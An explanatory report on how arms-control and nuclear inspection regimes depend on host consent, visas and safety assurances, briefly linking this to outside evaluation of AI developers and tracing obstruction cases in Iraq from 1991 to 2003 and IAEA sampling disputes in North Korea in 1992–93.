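# Inspection regimes that depend on the host's cooperation and assurances of safe passage

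## How inspectors get access, and where a host can stop them

An on-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to check whether a government or some other body is keeping a promise about what it builds, stores or does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that no material has gone into weapons. Russia and the United States have counted each other's missiles. The United Nations can assemble a team to find out whether someone has used a chemical or biological weapon. In each case, the inspectors need access to a place that another party, the host, controls. The host is usually the party whose conduct is in question, and it often controls the road to the site and the soldiers along it as well.

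Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are hosts in this sense when they admit outside evaluators. No state has yet agreed to international inspection of its computing, but if one did, inspectors would mostly examine hardware and files. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, and a large data centre holds thousands of them. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs as its developer intends. Compute is the number of operations needed to train or run a model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training.

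### Why a host agrees

International investigators have no coercive powers and must negotiate cooperation at every step, according to the Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026). The Washington research institute drew up the report after a December 2025 meeting of negotiators, planners and veterans of dangerous missions. A sovereign state has the right to control its own territory, so foreign inspectors normally need its consent to enter and to do their work.

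For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union withheld consent to on-site inspections. Its UN representative argued in 1948 that other states would learn all they wanted and then find a pretext to drop disarmament, according to *On-Site Inspections*, an Arms Control Association paper from about 2004. Moscow changed its position under Mikhail Gorbachev, and reciprocity probably made the change easier to accept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Americans X-ray missile canisters leaving a factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant near Salt Lake City. The parties carried out 851 inspections in 13 years, about 60 percent of them American. Inspections also help a host that is keeping its word to reassure others. Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, described inspection as the inspected party's chance to demonstrate its compliance.

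Other hosts agree because refusing would be worse for them. After 1991, Iraq admitted inspectors under a Security Council order and heavy sanctions. The Stimson Center study *U.N. Peacekeeping & Host-State Consent* (Sebastián and Gorur, 2018) advises governments to consider imposing or lifting sanctions, and donors to consider placing conditions on aid, when a host obstructs a UN mission.

Consent obtained this way tends to be limited. Sebastián and Gorur divide consent into acquiescence to a mission's presence, acceptance of its mandate, and commitment to the political process it supports. They call consent strong when a government offers all three, weak when only the acquiescence is certain, and compromised when even that is in doubt. Côte d'Ivoire took in peacekeepers in 2004 under French pressure, and its president then obstructed them. Sudan accepted a joint force of the UN and the African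 Union in Darfur on condition that all the troops be African, and kept out better-equipped Norwegian units. The Arms Control Association observes that the distinction between peacekeepers and inspectors becomes less clear once peacekeepers start examining military sites. Both also need visas, open roads and a government that doesn't interfere with them. When an inspection runs into trouble, it is usually because the host accepts the team's presence but objects to what it has come to find.

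### The legal basis

Most nuclear inspection rests on comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which the IAEA uses accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement, of indefinite duration (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). The IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, but it limits inspectors on routine visits to agreed "strategic points" and the records. If the information the state supplies is inadequate, the IAEA may seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it gets the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses,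 the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on it to act without delay, and can report the matter to the Security Council if verification remains impossible.

That arrangement works best at declared sites, the ones the host has reported. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which supplements the first agreement, was meant to address the arrangement's weakness at undeclared sites. It gives inspectors access to every part of the nuclear fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site, and lets them take environmental samples beyond the declared locations. These obligations apply only to states that have accepted the protocol.

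States of comparable strength can also inspect each other. The first strategic arms reduction treaty between Washington and Moscow, signed in 1991, provided for 12 types of inspection in a protocol of well over 100 pages, and a joint commission handled disputes so that inspectors did not have to settle them on site. A party that closes its own sites can expect to lose access to the other's. The Security Council, by contrast, can order a state to admit inspectors whether or not that state has signed any agreement, as it did with Iraq. Such an order removes the host's legal ground for refusal but does not supply vehicles, interpreters or guards.

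### One inspection, from request to report

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has unusually exact rules for getting an inspection team to a site. The treaty has not entered into force, so no reluctant government has tested them yet, but comparing them with the IAEA's template makes it easy to see where a host could obstruct an inspection. *On-Site Inspections*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), analyzes the rules paragraph by paragraph from the American side.

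If instruments pick up a suspicious tremor, a member state can request an inspection by supplying the location, the time and its evidence. If the treaty's Executive Council approves, the Director-General issues a mandate that names the team, the equipment and an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. The team has 60 days, which the Council can extend to 130. All this happens without the host's agreement. But according to the FAS analysis, the inspected party makes the final decision on any access, though if it closes a place, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means.

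The host must also approve the inspectors themselves, ideally long before anyone requests an inspection. Under the IAEA template, the agency sends the government each inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to answer. If it objects, then or at any later date, the IAEA must propose someone else. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. Under the test-ban treaty, silence counts as acceptance, and a government that has received notice of an inspection can no longer remove anyone from that team, apparently to prevent last-minute objections.

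Inspectors next need visas. Under the IAEA template, the host should issue these "as quickly as possible", while the test-ban treaty requires the host to issue them within 48 hours of the application or on arrival. The difference matters because a host can keep inspectors out by delaying their visas, without formally refusing them. Sebastián and Gorur report that in Sudan, 292 visa requests that the UN had submitted since January 2016 were still pending in March 2017.

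The host must also be told that the team is coming, which gives it time to clean up the site. For routine visits, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants and storage sites that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. A test-ban inspection team gives at least 24 hours' notice. The host has 12 hours to acknowledge the notice, but a late reply does not postpone the team's arrival.

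At the airport, the host may check the team's instruments and exclude any that lack approval. It must then do "everything in its power" to bring people and equipment safely to the area within 36 hours, and work must start within 72 hours of landing. That wording requires effort but doesn't guarantee passage, so a host that cites fighting along the road may be able to claim that it has done its duty. An unwilling host can also delay equipment at customs. In March 2017, 182 UN shipments were waiting in Sudanese customs, some of which had been there for a year.

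At the site, inspectors work with an escort and under managed access, which means agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to what they are checking. A host under the test-ban treaty can declare places within the inspection area restricted and limit the instruments that the team uses there. Few military powers would sign a treaty without such a provision, but it leaves the host to make the initial judgment about what is unrelated.

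Interviews get little protection. Neither the IAEA template's list of inspection activities nor the test-ban treaty's list of permitted techniques mentions them, although a test-ban team may ask the host to clear up ambiguities. The UN's guidelines for investigating alleged biological attacks do set standards for interviewing. The Stimson Center workshop judged witnesses to be as important as samples in those investigations, because an outbreak may be natural, accidental or deliberate. Witnesses have to go on living in the country after the team leaves. When UN staff investigated alleged mass rape in the Darfur village of Tabit in 2014, security and militia representatives were present, and Sebastián and Gorur conclude that this severely undermined the investigation.

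Samples and data must leave the country before an outside laboratory can examine them. IAEA inspectors watch the operator take samples. The inspectors receive duplicates and arrange shipping with the state. They may attach seals or install their own equipment only if the detailed arrangements with that state provide for it. The host of a test-ban inspection may examine every photograph, measurement and sample. It may also insist on using its own camera operator, keep the original photographs, and withhold any that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection.

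Finally, a host can hold up publication. The IAEA may give specific findings to its Board, but it may publish even a summary about safeguarded material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Hosts can also retaliate after a critical report. A UN official told Sebastián and Gorur that whenever the Darfur mission released a human rights report the government disliked, supplies stopped at once and visas stopped coming, for several months at a time. A body that will need more visas has a reason to soften its reports. In 2014 the Darfur mission was accused of failing to report accurately on crimes by government forces.

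Delay at any of these points does more damage when inspectors are keeping an unbroken record of where monitored items are. The IAEA template sets the intensity of inspection at larger facilities by what is needed to maintain this "continuity of knowledge" of the flow and inventory of nuclear material. If a seal on a store is still intact when an inspector returns after three months, the inspector can conclude that the contents have not changed and does not need to measure them again. If the host has broken the seal, the inspector must measure everything again, but the new measurements will not fill the gap in the record or show where any missing material went.

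### Permission, help and physical safety

An inspecting body depends on its host for legal permission, practical help and physical safety, and any one of these can fail even when the other two are in place. Legal permission covers the agreement, the list of inspectors, their visas and the right to enter a building. Practical help includes fuel, lodging, interpreters and telephone lines. At a nuclear plant, the operator's staff must also run the equipment, because IAEA inspectors may not run it themselves or give orders to the staff. Physical safety means that the team returns unharmed.

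Withdrawn permission is the easiest failure to prove, because there is generally a dated letter. Withheld help is harder to prove and can be just as effective at stopping a mission. The government of the Central African Republic never expelled its UN mission, but it banned the mission from flying at night. In October 2022 the ban delayed the evacuation of peacekeepers hit by an explosive and contributed to the deaths of three of them. The government lifted the ban for medical flights early in 2023, after protests in the Security Council. Bringing their own equipment makes inspectors only partly independent of the host, because aircraft need flight clearance and a test-ban team needs the host's consent to use its own radios.

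### What a safety assurance is worth

A safety assurance is a promise by a host or a warring party that inspectors may travel and work without being attacked or detained. The narrowest kind commits only the promising side's own forces not to fire on them. The test-ban treaty goes further by giving inspectors the protection diplomats have, so the host may not arrest them and must take all appropriate steps to prevent anyone from attacking them. For UN investigations of alleged biological or chemical attacks, the receiving state is expected to assure the security of the team and its equipment, samples and evidence, under an agreement with the UN.

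The arrangement assumes that the host state controls its territory. *Host-Country Consent in UN Peacekeeping* (Gregory and Sharland, 2023), another Stimson Center study, examines six missions where that was often untrue: the Central African Republic, South Sudan, Abyei, Lebanon, Cyprus and Western Sahara. In a civil war, the UN formally seeks consent only from the recognised government and obtains at most goodwill from other armed parties. A group that holds part of the inspectors' route may therefore have promised them nothing, so they need a separate assurance from each force along it, including forces whose legitimacy the host denies. The host may well resent that contact.

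Even when a government promises access, its soldiers do not always grant it. The study rests on 55 interviews with 63 people, and those who worked for missions in South Sudan and Abyei complained most about roadblocks. They said the officer in charge had never heard of the UN's immunities, or had no authorisation from his commander, or wanted a bribe. Sometimes he had no telephone to call for permission, or the office that issued approvals was closed for the weekend. Thirty-four of the 63 were mission leaders or staff and only two represented non-state parties, so the study is more useful for understanding how obstruction affects UN personnel than why a militia stops a convoy.

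In early 2020 South Sudan's army began requiring the UN mission to submit flight safety assurance documents and notices of its ground movements. The government said the notices were meant to keep it informed, but according to a 2023 Stimson Center report, they became permits in practice, and troops turned back any movement that lacked a stamped acknowledgement. The mission recorded more than 715 restrictions on its movement between 2017 and 2021. A host that issues assurances of safe passage trip by trip can refuse any trip by citing concern for the travellers' safety.

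In southern Lebanon, both Hezbollah and the Lebanese army obstructed UN peacekeepers. The government required the peacekeepers to coordinate their operations with the army, but the army was absent from about 80 percent of them, and Hezbollah routinely stopped patrols that went without it. The army kept the peacekeepers away from tunnels and firing ranges, citing political reasons or private property, although a 2022 Security Council resolution had authorised the mission to operate independently.

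Practitioners who had worked on inspections themselves reported much the same problem at the Stimson Center workshop. They drew on chemical weapons investigations in Syria, the destruction of chemical stocks in Libya, arms inspections in Russia and Ukraine, and the monitoring of Iraq. They said that a national government's political agreement had rarely guaranteed that lower-level authorities would act in line with it, even in countries without a civil war. This is the collective judgement of a small group, who gave no count of missions, but the range of countries gives it some weight. They advised the UN to plan every future investigation of a biological attack on the assumption that the location will be unsafe and the host unreliable, and to accept that a team may assemble and never deploy.

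## Iraq, 1991–2003: inspectors with a Security Council mandate

The inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had a mandate from the Security Council, so they did not have to bargain with Iraq for their powers. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition led by the United States had driven it out, and the Council had made disarmament a term of the formal ceasefire. The Arms Control Association judged the case unique because the inspectors had almost unlimited powers, including the right to destroy illegal weapons and factories at once. They still spent seven and a half years arguing over access to sites.

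### Three resolutions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's sites and supervise the destruction of the weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM could then add sites without Iraq's agreement, which the IAEA would normally have needed.

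In May 1991 Iraq promised that UNSCOM's staff and equipment could come and go "without delay or hindrance", a commitment that the White House later listed among those Iraq had broken. By the summer Iraq was obstructing inspectors. In August the Security Council responded with Resolution 707, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle. It also let the teams fly their own aircraft anywhere in Iraq and forbade Iraq to move or destroy evidence. In October Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring, under which Iraq had to accept whichever inspectors UNSCOM chose.

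Iraq continued to veto inspectors, hold back samples and close buildings, although it no longer had the right to do so. UNSCOM had no troops to force entry, and only a few Council members had the means to coerce Iraq. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from flying in on its own aircraft. France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq on 19 January, and Iraq then told UNSCOM that its flights could resume. But many of Iraq's refusals were no more serious than a delay of a few hours at a gate, and governments could hardly respond to those with bombing.

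Inspectors also depended on Iraq for information. Under the resolutions, Iraq was to declare its weapons and inspectors were to check the declaration. In a report attached to Annan's *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman from 1997, wrote that Iraq had acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep some banned capabilities. Iraq hid some weapons and secretly destroyed a large quantity of others, although the Council had required international supervision of the destruction. UNSCOM therefore had to do unplanned forensic work, for which the best evidence was in Iraqi files.

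Sanctions were supposed to give Iraq a reason to cooperate. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step, but there was no reward for partial progress. When Iraq blocked inspections in 1997 and 1998, the Council suspended its periodic sanctions reviews, which was probably a mild penalty for a government that did not expect to pass them. According to the Arms Control Association, China, France and Russia grew less willing to enforce either the inspections or the embargo because of the repeated confrontations, reports of civilian suffering under sanctions and the loss of trade.

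### From a car park to the presidential sites

The first serious clash came in June 1991, when Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets. The best-known stand-off came three months later, according to the United Nations' chronology, during an IAEA inspection from 21 to 30 September. The team found many documents about Iraq's effort to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq refused to let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the site's car park. *Iraq Blocking Weapons Inspections by U.N. Team* (Aita, 1991) reported that the team was said to have found several "carloads" of papers, and that the Council was already two weeks into a dispute over helicopter flights. Iraq let the team leave with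 the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.

The same kind of pressure worked less well at the Ministry of Agriculture in July 1992. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building held archives on banned programmes, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for more than three weeks. Access after such a delay was of little use because paper records could easily be removed in that time. What the inspectors found when they entered was consistent with someone having removed material.

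In March 1996 Iraq delayed entry to five sites by up to 17 hours. In June it refused access to sites UNSCOM was investigating for their part in hiding weapons. It refused another team one day after the Council condemned the first refusals in a resolution. Rolf Ekéus, then UNSCOM's chairman, went to Baghdad and worked out special rules between 19 and 22 June for "sensitive sites", a form of managed access for places Iraq said were important to its security.

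Such rules work only if nothing moves while the two sides talk. On 13 September 1997, aboard an UNSCOM helicopter, an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector who was photographing vehicles moving without authorisation inside a sensitive site. Four days later, a team waiting to enter another such site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping cans of ash into a nearby river. Butler concluded that the 1996 procedures had not allowed effective inspections and negotiated changes in December 1997, but a year later Iraq tried to apply the old rules again.

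That autumn Iraq also claimed a stronger exemption for "presidential sites". It turned inspectors away from three of them, and by January 1998 it was refusing access to eight. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent surveyors to measure the sites and then flew to Baghdad, where the UN and Iraq signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 February. Iraq again promised unrestricted access. In return, the UN promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty and dignity, and a special group with its own head and procedures would enter the eight sites. In a resolution, the Council endorsed the deal and threatened the "severest consequences" for any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*.

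Inspectors had made their first visits to all eight sites by 4 April. Visits arranged so far in advance were unlikely to uncover anything, so they served mainly to establish that no place was exempt. The improvement lasted less than six months, until Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament inspections on 5 August. On 31 October it stopped the monitoring as well. Four days later Butler told the Council that UNSCOM could no longer offer "any level of assurance" about Iraq's compliance, according to the United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events*.

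The Acronym Institute describes a concerted build-up of American and British forces in the Gulf the following week. Butler moved his staff to Bahrain on 11 November, giving their safety as his main reason. Iraq backed down on 14 November, and the inspectors returned on the 17th.

The inspectors had a month, in which the IAEA carried out 28 inspections at known sites and 11 at new ones, beginning with an intensified effort to restore its continuity of knowledge. On 14 December the IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. The next day Butler reported that UNSCOM had not received full cooperation. Most monitoring visits had gone smoothly, he wrote, but Iraq had answered only one of 12 requests for sets of documents. Iraqi representatives interrupted interviews and prompted the interviewees. At a Baath Party headquarters, where UNSCOM had what Butler called solid evidence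 of banned material, Iraq demanded a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for. At two other sites, the relevant material had been removed before the team arrived.

Iraq's representative told the Security Council that Butler had picked five incidents out of some 300 inspections. Russia's ambassador also called the report distorted. The proportion is a poor measure of cooperation because a host can hide something in one building and open all the others. But nobody established what, if anything, the Baath Party building contained.

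On the evening of 15 December, Butler told the Council's president that he was removing all his staff, again for their safety. They left on 16 December, and American and British air strikes began the same day, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999). An Iraqi promise of safe passage could not have protected the inspectors from those strikes. The withdrawal ended the site visits, and UNSCOM also suspended all its surveillance flights. Iraq stopped reporting its imports and sending the declarations that the monitoring plan required.

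### What the inspectors found anyway

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998). Iraq had declared some of this itself, but it admitted much of the rest only when inspectors had evidence from other sources.

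In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme, and in August it admitted only to defensive research. Foreign trade records suggested a larger programme. In 1988 Iraq had imported 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals used about 200 kilograms a year. In 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with documents, obtained from Israel, on its purchases from a British supplier. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied having put any agent into a weapon.

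Five weeks later, on 8 August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run all of Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. The government, no longer sure what he would reveal, withdrew the biological declaration it had just submitted and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. It then led inspectors to a mass of documents that it said Kamel had hidden at a chicken farm. Those papers led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and work on a nuclear weapon. Iraq had threatened to end all cooperation at the end of August, and it dropped that threat too.

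Import records had forced Iraq's first biological admission before Kamel defected, but his defection produced information that four years of site visits had not. UNSCOM believed that even the chicken-farm collection was incomplete and that Iraq had held back whole categories of records. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM, drew on the chicken-farm papers for its history of the programmes, the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007).

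Trade evidence continued to produce results. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted advanced missile parts on their way to Iraq, and UNSCOM recovered similar parts from the Tigris, where Iraqis involved in the purchase had allegedly dumped them. In December 1998 interviews on the biological programme yielded nothing new, but later that month inspectors showed Iraq documents on another undeclared import of growth media, and Iraq admitted the import and revised its figures.

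UNSCOM used cameras and tags for the narrower purpose of showing that equipment Iraq was allowed to keep stayed within the limits. In June 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install remote-controlled cameras at two missile engine test stands, but it agreed after the Council warned of serious consequences. Inspectors also tagged missiles. In December 1998 they checked the tags on 249 of them, confirmed that Iraq had used another in a test flight, and found no sign of illegal modification. The checks were good evidence about known missiles but could not rule out others that UNSCOM had never seen.

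Surveillance from the air covered a much wider area. UNSCOM had helicopters, a French-built Mirage for medium altitudes and, from August 1991, an American U-2 spy plane for high-altitude photography. Aircraft could reach places where Iraq had closed the road, but they flew within range of Iraqi air defences. Only the United States could supply a U-2 and its pilots.

### Iraq's complaint about spying

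Iraq objected to the U-2 almost from the beginning, complaining that it repeatedly flew over Baghdad and over transport and communication networks unrelated to banned weapons. American analysts examined the pictures but had more than they could handle. With UNSCOM's approval, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, and other inspectors regularly took U-2 imagery for analysis to Israel, with which Iraq was formally at war.

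UNSCOM needed help from intelligence agencies because it had to choose which of thousands of buildings to enter, and a host that hides things won't say where to look. A PBS chronology of the inspections dates the start of UNSCOM's reliance on foreign agencies to 1991. But information could also flow from UNSCOM to the agencies. UNSCOM suspected that the security services protecting Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons records, so equipment for intercepting their communications might help inspectors find those records, but it might also help an air force locate him.

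On 29 October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave and that the U-2 flights stop. It expelled the Americans on 13 November, and UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff in response. They all returned eight days later under an agreement between Iraq and Russia. In January 1998 Iraq blocked another team, saying it had too many American and British members. Outsiders could easily dismiss the complaint as a pretext at the time, because Iraq had obvious reasons to want less capable inspectors.

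Better evidence emerged in January 1999, when the Washington Post reported that CIA engineers working as UN technicians had installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites without Butler's knowledge. According to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*, the United States admitted that month that inspectors had installed equipment used to spy on Saddam Hussein. Ritter alleged that the purpose was to target Saddam in the bombing. Butler denied that foreign agencies had used UNSCOM as cover, and he disputed several of Ritter's statements. Ritter's claim about targeting remains an allegation by a participant who had fallen out with his former employers, but there is much stronger evidence that at least one government used the inspections for its own espionage.

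This and the air strikes came within weeks of each other, so the damage each did is hard to separate. Together they ended UNSCOM. The Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, with Russia, China and France among the four members that abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new body. No UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspector worked in Iraq for almost four years. The fear that inspectors' findings may guide an attack persists, and Iran has since raised it about its own nuclear sites.

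### UNMOVIC and the U-2

UNMOVIC's design reflected the scandal. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's experts had been on loan from governments that continued to pay them. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the new commission, said he would "throw them out" if he found any of his staff working for other agencies.

Iraq admitted UNMOVIC only when the United States was openly preparing to invade. Resolution 1441, of 8 November 2002, repeated the demand for unrestricted access and added the right for inspectors to interview anyone in private, at a place they chose. Inspections began on 27 November. By the time they ended, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN inspector had visited before, according to its report to the Council in May 2003. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council on 7 March that his teams had made 218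 inspections at 141 sites. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, had reported in January that Iraq was giving access to every site, promptly in all but one case, but was doing much less to settle the old questions about its weapons.

The main dispute over access concerned the U-2. Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq refused to guarantee the aircraft's safety unless UNMOVIC met conditions that went beyond both Resolution 1441 and past practice. Iraqi gunners were firing at American and British planes patrolling the no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and Iraq argued that it could not guarantee the safety of a U-2 in the same airspace. The argument had some merit, since a high-altitude American aircraft might be difficult to tell apart from the others, but it also let Iraq block the flights without openly refusing them.

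Iraq had made a similar move in April 1992, when it called for a halt to UNSCOM's surveillance flights and said the aircraft and pilot might be in danger. After the Council objected, Iraq said it did not intend to take military action against them. A later Iraqi account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, claims that Iraqi air defences kept UNSCOM's aircraft safe and that no inspector was ever under threat in more than seven years. The claim is false as stated. Besides the warning shots of 1991 and the assault aboard the helicopter in 1997, a United Nations (1994) report records that an Iraqi fired on an UNSCOM convoy that January and a crowd stoned an UNSCOM helicopter during a medical evacuation in April. Still, Iraq never shot down an UNSCOM U-2, so its assurance had some value.

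Iraq gave way on U-2 surveillance flights on 10 February 2003, and the first flight for UNMOVIC followed on the 17th. Inspections had by then been under way for nearly 12 weeks and would end just over four weeks later. In those last weeks UNMOVIC also supervised the destruction of dozens of Al Samoud 2 missiles, which its experts had judged capable of flying farther than 150 kilometres. Iraq supplied the names of hundreds of people who it said had taken part in destroying its old weapons. Blix later argued that with more time the outcome might have been very different. The United States advised the inspectors to leave, Annan ordered them out on 17 March, and they left the next day. The invasion began on 20 March. This was the second time inspectors had to leave because members of the Security Council, which had sent them, were about to attack Iraq.

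### The weapons that were not there

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more resources, more time and better access than any UN team before it. The Arms Control Association points out that the group reached essentially the same result as UNMOVIC and the IAEA. Charles Duelfer, a former UNSCOM deputy chairman, led the group when it published its main report in 2004. It found no stockpiles, only a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Conetta (2003), in *Disarming Iraq*, had already credited UNSCOM with destroying, or confirming the loss of, a large amount of weapons and production equipment.

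The governments that went to war had therefore drawn the wrong conclusion from Iraq's behaviour. A refusal is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a host without weapons would be less likely to refuse. In 1998 Butler was careful to write only that Iraq's claims to have disarmed could not be accepted without further verification. Others treated the missing proof as a count of the weapons Iraq still had. Blix's correction was that "you cannot say that, simply because something is unaccounted for, it exists".

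Outside intelligence did not settle the matter either. On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented satellite images to the Council that he said showed decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. They were probably water trucks, and inspectors had earlier seen them there up close.

Several things explain why Iraq acted as if it had stocks to hide. One is that it did have them at first. In March 1992 it admitted leaving 89 missiles and some chemical weapons out of its declarations, and said it had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer. Because it had done this without witnesses, it could not easily prove it later, even when it wanted to. Iraq may also have obstructed inspectors to protect other secrets. The Arms Control Association suggests that Iraq's worst behaviour might have been a reaction to inspectors getting close to papers on defence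 plans or the leadership. Given the revelations about espionage, Iraq's fear of exposing such papers looks reasonable.

Duelfer's group identified another motive for withholding full cooperation, one that UN inspectors had been poorly placed to see. Saddam regarded Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, as his most dangerous neighbour, and he wanted its leaders to remain unsure whether he still had chemical weapons. This evidence calls for some caution because it comes largely from interviews with Saddam and his officials in captivity. If it is right, full cooperation carried a risk that the Council never took into account in its sanctions, because Iran's leaders would also have learned of any public UN finding that Iraq had disarmed.

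## North Korea since 1992: inspection refused, then monitoring from outside

Inspectors in Iraq needed foreign trade records and a defector to expose the largest false declarations, but in North Korea the IAEA found signs of a false declaration within about two months of starting work, in samples that the country had let it take. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking the report that month.

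The key sites were at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, where a small reactor had been running since 1986. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. Before anyone can use this plutonium in a bomb, a chemical plant must dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. North Korea had nearly finished such a plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods, and had recovered about 100 grams of plutonium. That is too little for even a crude bomb, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994).

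### What the samples showed

At the plant, inspectors took samples of the finished plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. North Korean technicians had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and the country's officials said some of the technicians received excessive doses of radiation.

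The wipes revealed when the plant had separated plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, at a known rate. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, so analysts can calculate how long ago the plutonium was separated by measuring how much americium has built up since. The IAEA's analyses suggested separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than a single one in 1990.

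Isotopes also helped the IAEA check whether the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Reprocessing hardly changes that share, because isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions. The traces of plutonium left in the waste should have matched the finished product, but they did not. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA before he led UNMOVIC, compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. The mismatch meant there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared. The ratios also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

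North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment, which used fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the larger reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support its case. The claim about mixed waste might be easier to test now, although an inspector would still have to obtain a sample. In computer simulations, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, 2024) recovered the irradiation and age of two batches of waste from one mixed sample.

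Isotope ratios show the composition of plutonium but not how much of it exists. The undeclared plutonium might amount to only a few tens of grams if it came from the research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not show which was the case.

### The suspected waste sites

The missing waste could help answer that question, and it would be much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

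American satellites had photographed Yongbyon for years, and in the autumn of 1992 the IAEA began to receive information from member states about two suspected waste sites there. One was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant. Early photographs showed two storeys and a pair of trenches running to the plant, which suggested pipes. Later ones showed earth piled around the lower storey. IAEA officials had visited the building in September under a standing invitation to see any site in the country. Their hosts told them it had one storey. The officials saw only military equipment, and they had brought no instruments that could detect a basement.

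The other suspected site was outdoors and had a pattern of round and square holes like those at waste stores beside Soviet-supplied reactors elsewhere, including one in Iraq that the IAEA knew well. Later pictures showed earth over the holes, no road, and newly planted trees and shrubs. Blix dated this work to autumn 1992, after the IAEA had begun asking about its sample results, but an American official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began.

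The photographs alone could not establish what was underground, but together with the samples they gave the IAEA a specific reason to ask for access to two places.

### The request for a special inspection

The IAEA may seek a special inspection when a host's information is inadequate. Such an inspection is either additional to the routine visits or covers places and records that they do not. The agency had never used this power to enter an undeclared site, so Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would accept more easily. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993.

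North Korea refused because the sites were military and the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA offered to discuss managed access but maintained that a host could not exempt a suspected waste store by putting military equipment there. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures at a closed meeting, and on 25 February it called on North Korea to grant access without delay.

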